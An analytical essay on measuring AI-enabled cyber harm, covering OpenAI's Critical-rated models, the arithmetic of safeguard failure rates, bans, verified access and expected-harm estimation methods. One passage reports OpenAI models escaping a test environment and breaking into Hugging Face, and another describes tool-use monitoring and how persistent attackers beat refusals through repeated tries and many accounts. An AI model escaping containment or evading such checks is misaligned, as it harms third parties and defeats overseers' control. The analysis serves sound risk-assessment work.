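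The legal document divides cyber capability into three tiers. The highest matches Critical, and the middle one resembles High but refers to uplift for "small organizations". The lowest includes material help with live operations that use known methods, and one of OpenAI's examples is a coordinated campaign against several organizations. So a model could help beginners carry out many ordinary breaches and still be in the lowest tier, as long as it didn't automate the work.

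### How OpenAI has applied its levels

OpenAI has used both levels, and it required less proof than the definitions might suggest. Its best model's score on one set of hacking challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the company had begun planning as though every new model could reach High.

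In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI says it has done this when it couldn't rule out that a model had reached a threshold, even without direct evidence that it had. Along with the model, it introduced a program that places fewer restrictions on security work for customers who verify their identity.

GPT-6 Astra followed the same pattern. OpenAI announced on August 7 that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities, and on September 1 it classified Astra as its first Critical model. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and it gave only a small group of testers access to the full capabilities.

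The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but the framework itself didn't specify them. OpenAI worked them out while Astra was in development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models, stricter isolation from the internet, and automated monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. If the monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

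These measures were also a response to an incident in July, when OpenAI's own models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects both events to the planned revision of the framework. OpenAI wants the revision to combine monitoring, alignment and security throughout a model's development. It hasn't suggested that it will start adding up small harms, and its new rules mostly concern what one very capable model might do.

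On November 5 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model that it also rates Critical. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI used the model to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* puts the project's cost at $1.2 million, which is roughly $1,300 per flaw.

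So far, only selected customers of Daybreak Red, a program for authorized work such as penetration testing, can use the model. They face additional identity checks and must connect from approved network addresses to use high-risk tools, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. OpenAI plans to extend access to every approved Daybreak Red customer.

### Why one safeguard can pass one test and fail the other

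Suppose 1% of harmful requests get past a model's safeguards. If 100,000 novices each try once, 1,000 of them get help. The safeguards stop the other 99%, which might be enough to keep defenders from being overwhelmed. But one determined actor who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance of failing every time is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

| Harmful requests that get through | Novices helped, if 100,000 try once each | Chance that one actor succeeds in 300 tries |
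|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 26% |
| 0.017% | 17 | 5% |

To keep the single actor's chance down to 5%, the safeguards must let through no more than about one request in 5,800, which would make them almost 60 times stricter than the safeguards that stopped 99% of the novices. If a company reports only the percentage of requests it blocks, readers may therefore judge its protection against many novices accurately but overestimate its protection against a persistent expert.

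Real attempts aren't independent, though. If a model refuses a request however the user phrases it, 300 tries are no better than one. Somebody may also discover a trick that works every time. Safeguards that fail completely for about four days a year and work perfectly the rest of the time have an average failure rate of about 1%, but if 100,000 novices hear about the trick and use it on those days, all of them get help. How quickly a company fixes a known weakness can therefore matter as much for cumulative uplift as its average refusal rate.

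Account bans have the reverse effect. If a company bans users after ten refused requests, the persistent actor's chance of success with one account falls from 95% to about 10%. Novices who try only once never reach the limit. The actor can get back to 300 tries by opening 30 accounts, so bans work much better when new accounts require proof of identity.

Banning novices is also difficult because a detector can flag far more innocent users than attackers. If a service has 100 million users, of whom 100,000 are would-be attackers, a detector that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90,000 attackers and about a million innocent people. Automatically banning everyone flagged would be unacceptable, and reviewing each case would take enormous effort. By contrast, a company looking for one dangerous group can have investigators study a few hundred suspicious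 accounts.

OpenAI's framework describes monitoring as adequate if it can stop malicious users before they cause "an unacceptable scale of harm". This test makes sense for one user planning a large attack, but a novice who steals $100,000 might never reach that scale alone, even if 20,000 others do the same. To apply the test to cumulative uplift, OpenAI would have to set a limit on the harm all its users cause together.

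Verified access has almost the opposite strengths. It excludes nearly all novices, because a beginner with no security job can't easily pass as a professional penetration tester. It protects less well against one capable attacker. Suppose a program has 5,000 approved users, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being malicious or losing control of their account to someone who is. The chance of at least one such case is about 63%. That risk would matter little if the model enabled only petty theft, but if one person could use it to cause a catastrophe, the program also needs to monitor its approved users closely.

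### What happens when open-weight models catch up

None of these safeguards can stop someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. A closed model's safeguards therefore offer protection at most until an open-weight model of similar ability appears.

That took about four months for GLM 5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 also succeeded on AISI's simulated company network within months of the first closed model to do so. These are only two comparisons, and a model that matches another on one test can still be well behind in other respects.

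A four-month delay has a different value for each kind of uplift. If safeguards prevent novices from doing $100 million of damage a month, four months of protection prevent $400 million of damage, even if the novices then get an equivalent model and defenders have done nothing in the meantime. One actor planning a $10 billion attack can wait, so the delay helps only if defenders use it to fix the flaws the actor needs, or if the opportunity passes.

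OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a period when defenders have an advantage that may be temporary. It urges governments and AI companies to help defenders find and fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available. Many organizations take more than four months to finish installing patches.

Access rules can also slow defenders. The Vanguard USA cites security researchers who complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue, the tier of OpenAI's program meant for defenders, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. The disadvantage grows as open-weight models improve, because strict rules then keep fewer attackers from getting a capable model but still restrict the same defenders. A small hospital with no security staff is unlikely to apply for verified access, so it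 depends on its software suppliers to use the four months well.

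## How each kind of uplift can be measured

Most tests of AI models measure the chance that an attack succeeds. This is a good starting point for measuring concentrated uplift, which depends on one operation against one large target. Cumulative uplift also depends on how many people attack and how often they try, and almost no test measures either. Researchers have had to use expert estimates and their own assumptions instead, and their results depend heavily on whose estimates they use.

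### What each test can show

The table matches the main kinds of test to the four factors of the harm formula.

| Test | Number of attackers | Attempts per attacker | Chance of success | Harm per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | No | Only a hint, from cost and speed | Yes, for single steps | No |
| Cyber ranges | No | Only a hint, from cost and speed | Yes, for a whole attack, usually without defenders | No |
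| Human trials | No | Only a hint, from time saved | Yes, for people like the participants | No |
| Monitoring of misuse | A minimum, from the people caught | Partly, for the people caught | Sometimes, if the records show how the attack ended | Rarely |

A capture-the-flag task usually covers one step of an attack, and testers can cheaply run dozens of them to compare models. Cybench, a widely used set of 40 tasks, ranks them by how long the fastest human team took. Murray and colleagues point out that this ranking is noisy, since a task may take a long time only because it is tedious. A model that solves the harder tasks would probably help with the same step in a real attack, but no formula turns the score into a probability.

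A cyber range tests the steps of an attack together, so one lucky result isn't enough. This makes it the better test for concentrated uplift. Human trials add a person using the AI. They also hint at how often people could attack, because someone who finishes twice as fast could attack twice as often. But researchers ask the volunteers in these trials to attack a practice system, and no trial has tested how many of them would attack a real one.

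Monitoring is the only method in the table that covers real offenders. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, to decide which types of attack to test. Such records give only a minimum number of attackers. The true number could be slightly higher or a hundred times higher, depending on how many people escape detection or use models that nobody monitors.

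Rodriguez and colleagues also suggest measuring what attacks cost, much as economists measure inflation through the price of a typical basket of goods. Analysts could track the price of a basket of typical attacks, using tests that record how long AI takes over the most expensive steps, how often it succeeds, how much expertise the user needs and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets. Cheaper attacks mean more attempts, but to predict how many more, analysts would need to know how many potential attackers are close to breaking even.

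A fixed test can underestimate even the chance of success. Princeton CITP notes that attackers get clear feedback when a break-in works, so they can keep adjusting their prompts and tools until one does.

### From test scores to expected harm

Murray and colleagues, many of whom work at SaferAI, an organization that develops risk management methods for AI, have made the most detailed attempt to get from test scores to all four factors. Their method has six steps:

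1. They choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. They favored attacks that are common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI, and arrived at nine.
2. For each scenario they set up the four factors of the harm formula, and they split the chance of success into the tactics that the attack requires.
3. They estimate a baseline in which AI gives attackers no useful help. The figures come from past incidents, police and government reports, and security companies, and an outside expert reviews each model.
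4. They pick a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) as an indicator for each factor. They use Cybench for steps that need cryptography or inventive use of tools, and BountyBench, which contains real flaws that companies paid researchers to report, for steps that exploit software.
5. Experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
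6. A computer simulation combines the estimates into a range for the expected harm per year.

The fifth step takes the most work. For ransomware against small firms, the model has ten factors, and each expert made 50 estimates, one for each factor at each of five levels of difficulty. Each estimate includes a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts worked alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop, and then estimated everything again. This is a version of the Delphi method, which lets people learn from one another's arguments without having to agree. Murray and colleagues invited 43 experts, and nine accepted.

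That was enough for only one scenario. For the other eight, they had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts with different backgrounds. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

Each of the simulation's many runs picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run preserves any correlation between that expert's answers. An expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces some very high totals, which would be rarer if each run mixed factors from different experts.

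Placing a real AI system on the difficulty scale also requires rough approximations. The best published system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would exceed 113, so the method treats the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and no others. The system had actually solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder tasks.

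### What the nine models found

The results below compare the best AI of October 2025 with the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, so the direction of each change is more useful than its size.

| Scenario | Attacker class | Expected harm per year | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | OC1 | Higher (largest increase) | Higher |
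| Data theft with purchased passwords | OC2 | Higher | No improvement |
| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | OC2 | Higher | Higher |
| Flooding a company's services with traffic | OC3 | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware against small firms | OC3 | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware against large firms | OC3 | Lower | Higher |
| Disrupting a regional power utility | OC4 | Higher | Higher |
| Disrupting a major power utility | OC4 | Higher | Higher |
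| Espionage against a weapons maker | OC5 | Lower | No improvement |

Expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. Apart from the large increase in phishing, attackers' skill had no clear relationship to how much they gained. This is weak evidence against both the view that AI mainly helps beginners and the view that it mainly helps experts.

Volume uplift, the increase in the total number of attacks, was largest for phishing and for data theft with purchased passwords. Attackers using purchased passwords caused more harm even though each attempt was no more likely to work. Volume fell in the espionage scenario. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason for a change in expected harm. The language model's reasons included the greater risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure, which suggests that its answers assumed attackers would hold back even when AI made attempts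 quicker.

The evidence on target uplift was mixed. More gangs attacked small firms with ransomware, but few additional gangs moved up to large firms. Stronger AI drew attackers toward larger power utilities, but successful attacks on them increased less than on smaller ones.

When Murray and colleagues assumed an AI system that could solve every benchmark task, expected harm rose well above the 2025 level. That assumption is now plausible for Cybench, one of the two benchmarks. Anterola and colleagues reported in July 2026 that the best models solved about 93% of its tasks, and they rejected Cybench as an indicator for that reason.

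**Two suspicious decreases.** It is odd that AI should reduce the harm from espionage and from ransomware against large firms, since attackers could just not use it. The language model argued that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and get in their way. But Murray and colleagues also found that it often gave much narrower ranges than the baseline had, and this alone can lower the average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a distribution whose average is

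average = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6

Suppose the baseline estimate for a ransom payment has a lowest value of $50,000, a best guess of $100,000 and a highest value of $1 million. The average is about $242,000. If the estimator then raises the best guess to $120,000 to account for AI, but gives a range of only $90,000 to $150,000, the average falls to $120,000. The average halves even though the estimator thinks AI increases the typical ransom by a fifth. This invented example shows why the two decreases deserve little weight.

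### Why experts disagree about the number of attackers

The nine human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of a ransom, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI system became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But the workshop discussion suggests that the experts also had different ideas about how crime works.

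A better score on a hacking benchmark can't settle whether AI would increase the number of ransomware gangs or change whom they target. Some thought AI would bring in new gangs, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. Others replied that the hardest part of joining the business isn't technical. LockBit, a large ransomware operation, had asked new affiliates for a one-bitcoin deposit, and victims are more likely to believe threats from a gang with a known name. A third view was that the number of gangs might stay near the assumed 200 while more of them targeted small firms.

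The experts also had trouble judging the last step of the attack, getting the victim to pay. Many said they couldn't tell from a coding test whether a model would be good at negotiating a ransom.

Confident experts did not necessarily agree with the group either. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the average, as one might expect if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation was as high as 0.8 for some experts and close to zero for others.

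The language model's probability estimates differed from the human experts' by no more than 15%, and by less than 6% on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound because the formula multiplies the factors. If the estimates for attackers and for attempts were both 70% too low, the total would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of what it should be. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

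This matters most for cumulative uplift. For a single actor planning one attack, the numbers of attackers and attempts are both one, so most of the uncertainty is in the chance of success and the harm. For many attackers, the two most disputed factors can change the estimate tenfold. The eight scenarios without human estimates may therefore understate cumulative uplift, though nobody knows whether the nine humans or the language model came closer to the truth.

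### A proposed common threshold

Anterola and colleagues instead use expected harm to compare company thresholds and propose a minimum that all developers would share. They divide cybercrime into ten pathways and use the shorter harm formula (attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success) to calculate how much harm AI adds to each. They then multiply the result by a release multiplier, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use over the internet, 2 for an open-weight model, and close to 0 for one that only the developer's staff can use.

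The pathways fall into five attacker tiers, from AT1 (low-skilled attackers who make huge numbers of attempts) to AT5 (nation-state-level attackers). RAND's OC classes inspired the tiers, but the two scales aren't interchangeable.

The baseline total of $500 billion a year comes from the cybercrime estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues. Almost everything else is an assumption. Anterola and colleagues chose each pathway's number of attempts, chance of success and harm so that the ten pathways would add up to $500 billion. They also chose the figures for AI's effect and for most of the release multipliers, and they say nobody should base release decisions on these values without independent checks.

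One example of the calculation covers ransomware attacks by affiliates on small and medium-sized businesses, which is an AT2 pathway. The AI system in this example is Claude Mythos Preview, with public access.

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts without AI | 500,000 | 20% | $550,000 | $55 billion |
| Attempts added by AI | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |

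With open weights, the $8.25 billion doubles to $16.5 billion. If the developer filters out harmful requests, the multiplier is 0.58 and the added harm is about $4.8 billion. If only verified customers have access, the multiplier falls to 0.005 and the added harm to about $41 million. The multiplier for verified access is 90 times higher for states (AT5) than for petty criminals (AT1), because a state can pose as a legitimate customer much more easily.

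The calculation applies the 30% success rate with AI only to the 50,000 extra attempts. It leaves the original 500,000 at 20%, as if no existing criminals had started using AI. If they too succeeded 30% of the time, successful attacks would rise from 100,000 a year without AI to 165,000, and the added harm would be $35.75 billion, more than four times the calculation's figure. Making the same change for all six pathways in the three lower tiers would raise AI's total contribution from $67.9 billion to about $164 billion. Existing criminals would probably be among the first to use a better tool, so this is a serious omission in an estimate of cumulative uplift.

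Other assumptions raise the total. For attacks on large companies, Anterola and colleagues assume a 60% chance of success because Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but nobody was defending the simulated network. Multiplying their estimates for the separate steps of such an attack gives only 8.4%. They acknowledge the sevenfold difference but do not resolve it. Using the lower figure would cut the total to about $52 billion.

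Under the proposed minimum threshold, a developer would have to add safeguards once its model, given a budget of 100 million tokens, completed the simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. This threshold doesn't use any of the dollar figures above. The proposal also includes higher thresholds for finding flaws without human help and for breaking into hardened targets.

Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the model's success rate to be above zero, so that a decision doesn't depend on one lucky run. But with the method they name, a single success is enough to meet this requirement. One success in ten attempts gives a lower limit of about 0.25%. The rule therefore tests only whether the model ever succeeds, which becomes more likely with more attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10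 attempts, and a 92% chance in 50. Anterola and colleagues want testers to fix the number of attempts in advance but don't propose one.

The threshold also fits concentrated uplift much better than cumulative uplift. In the proposal's calculation, a model that never completes the simulated attack still adds $49.9 billion a year in harm, nearly all of it through phishing, simple malware, invoice fraud and ransomware against smaller firms. That model would not trigger the safeguards. These figures are assumptions, so they can't prove that such a model would do that much harm, but they do show that a test of a complex intrusion is a poor way to detect the harm from many simple attacks.

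### A yearly total and a limit for one incident

Anterola and colleagues compare their yearly totals with SB 53's figure of $1 billion for a single incident. They estimate that safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of public access to bring the total below $1 billion. They describe this figure as a reference point for scale, not as a test of whether a model breaks the law.

Their assumptions put the yearly total at 68 times the reference figure but make an extra billion-dollar incident very unlikely. Only the two AT5 pathways have an average harm above $1 billion per success, with $3 billion for disrupting critical infrastructure and $10 billion for a strategic attack on a whole country. AI adds 1.2 attempts a year to the first, each with a 0.2% chance of success, and 0.24 attempts a year to the second, each with a 0.1% chance. Together, these add about one success every 380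 years.

The second result depends almost entirely on the added attempts' low chances of success. Anterola and colleagues reason that AI would draw less skilled people into these difficult attacks and that most of them would fail. If the added attempts succeeded as often as existing ones do in the model, 10% of the time, the chance of at least one extra attack of this size would be about 13% a year. The yearly total would rise by less than 1%, from $67.9 billion to $68.5 billion. An analyst who looked only at the total would hardly notice that concentrated uplift had become about 50 times greater.

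The baseline for these attacks is also doubtful. It implies about seven successful attacks a year that cost at least $3 billion each, including more than one that costs $10 billion. That is hard to reconcile with the public record, in which NotPetya is still exceptional nine years later. The harm across all pathways had to total $500 billion, so assigning more to rare attacks left less for common ones, and no independent data determined the split.

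A yearly total is a sensible measure of cumulative uplift, but a lawmaker who wanted to limit that uplift would have to choose a maximum yearly total.

### What nobody has measured

**Would-be attackers.** No dataset shows how many people would attack someone if they had the ability. AI companies could get a better estimate with capture–recapture, which biologists use to count animals. Suppose one company identifies 1,000 malicious users, another identifies 800, and 80 people are on both lists. The second company has found 8% of the malicious users on the first company's list. If it has also found 8% of all malicious users, there are about 800 / 0.08, or 10,000, in total. The method assumes that being caught by one company doesn't affect the chance of being caught by the other. Careful attackers evade both, so the true number would probably be higher.

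To measure changes over time, researchers could put thousands of decoy company servers online with weaknesses that AI agents can exploit but older automated tools can't, and count the intruders before and after a popular agent comes out. One person running many agents might look like many people, so researchers would need to group intrusions by shared infrastructure and habits.

**Attackers who switch models.** If 10,000 criminals take up a new model, and 8,000 of them were already getting the same results from another, the new model has increased the abilities of at most 2,000. To measure switching, companies could check whether people banned from one service reappear on another with the same payment details or malware. Privacy law would limit what they could share, but an independent body could do the matching and publish only totals.

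The same harm can also fall into two categories. In the SaferAI scenario about stolen passwords, most of the damage occurs after another criminal buys the passwords and uses them for ransomware, so adding this scenario to the ransomware ones could count that damage twice. Murray and colleagues suggest linking the models so that the output of one crime becomes the input of the next. Anterola and colleagues also treat their pathways as separate and recommend a diagram of how attacks lead to one another.

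**Attacks that succeed together.** How bad the worst year could be depends on whether thousands of attackers succeed for the same reason. Insurers could help measure this by recording the date, software flaw and supplier involved in each claim. Researchers could test AI's role more directly in the laboratory by having many copies of one agent search a product for flaws, repeating the search with agents built on other models, and counting how often they find the same flaws. If most copies find the same flaw, attackers who rely on that model are likely to succeed or fail in the same years.

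**How defenders respond.** Murray and colleagues leave new defenses out of their models, partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Anterola and colleagues also assume no help for defenders in their main estimate of $67.9 billion. They calculate that the total would fall to $43.1 billion if AI-assisted defense prevented half of the added harm in the two lowest tiers, and to about $18 billion if it prevented all of it.

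A better trial would give AI to attackers only, to defenders only, to both and to neither. The following results are invented.

| | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 20% of attacks succeed | 10% succeed |
| Attackers with AI | 40% succeed | 18% succeed |

If defenders had no AI, a trial would show that AI doubles attackers' success rate. When both sides have AI, the rate falls slightly, from 20% to 18%. Since many small organizations will be late to adopt AI, researchers should report all four results and estimate how many victims are in each column.

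**One model's share.** Attackers often use several AI systems, and a company deciding about its own model needs to know how much that model contributed. Murray and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to divide an increase in harm among the four factors. The same method could divide it among models. Each model's share would be the harm it adds when it appears, averaged over every order in which the models might have appeared.

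In the earlier case, five equally capable agents together add $100 billion a year. Whichever agent arrives first adds the whole amount, and the other four add nothing. Each agent is first in one fifth of the possible orders, so its share is $20 billion, and the five shares add up to the real total. This is a fair way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't predict what would happen if one company withdrew its agent. A company deciding whether to release its agent still needs the smaller, marginal figure. Calculating either figure would require records from several companies of what attackers did with each model.

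### Average harm, large losses and defenders' workload

The earlier invented examples show what three possible measures would reveal. In each example, expected harm with AI available is $400 million a year.

| | Average harm per year | Chance of a year above $1 billion | Successful attacks for defenders to deal with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd of independent attackers | $400 million | Almost zero | About 4,000 every year |
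| Crowd that succeeds or fails together | $400 million | 5% | 2,000 in most years, 42,000 in a bad one |
| Single actor | $400 million | 4% | None in most years, one in a bad one |

Average harm is the easiest measure to add up across different crimes, and researchers can sometimes check it. Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper that if a model predicts a tenfold increase and yearly losses don't change, someone can go back and find the mistake. But researchers can't use average harm to tell the three cases apart. A few extreme values can also change the average a lot. In the human experts' estimates for ransomware against small firms, the average was higher than three quarters of the simulated outcomes.

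The probability of exceeding a set loss is the natural measure of concentrated uplift, and it also captures the risk that many novice attackers succeed at the same time. Other industries already set limits on such probabilities. The methodology paper cites the US aviation rule that a failure which would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Aircraft have standard parts and fly enough hours to provide evidence for such a figure, but catastrophic cyberattacks are too rare to provide similar evidence. If the annual chance of one were 4%, there would still be a 66% chance of seeing none in ten years, compared with 90% if it were 1%.

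Simulations like SaferAI's don't yet supply this probability either. Their ranges mostly describe uncertainty about the average loss rather than how much losses vary from year to year. If every expert agreed that the single actor had exactly a 4% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, the simulation would give $400 million with no uncertainty. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability that losses exceed a given amount.

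Defenders' workload is the closest measure of whether the balance is breaking. Response teams already know how many incidents arrive, how many hours each one takes and how many are still open. If arrivals approach the number a team can close, delays will grow quickly, and this may be visible months before anyone has reliable figures for losses. Teams can measure workload without knowing how many attackers there are or which model they used. Workload figures would almost completely miss a single actor, and a simple count would treat a nuisance and a hospital shutdown alike, so teams should also record each incident's severity.

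The organizations most likely to be overwhelmed keep the worst records. A bank can produce these figures for any week, while a clinic with no security staff may not know that it has had an incident. Regional response centers or the companies that manage small firms' computers could collect the data instead, tracking a fixed group of clients so that a rise in incidents doesn't just reflect a rise in the number of clients.
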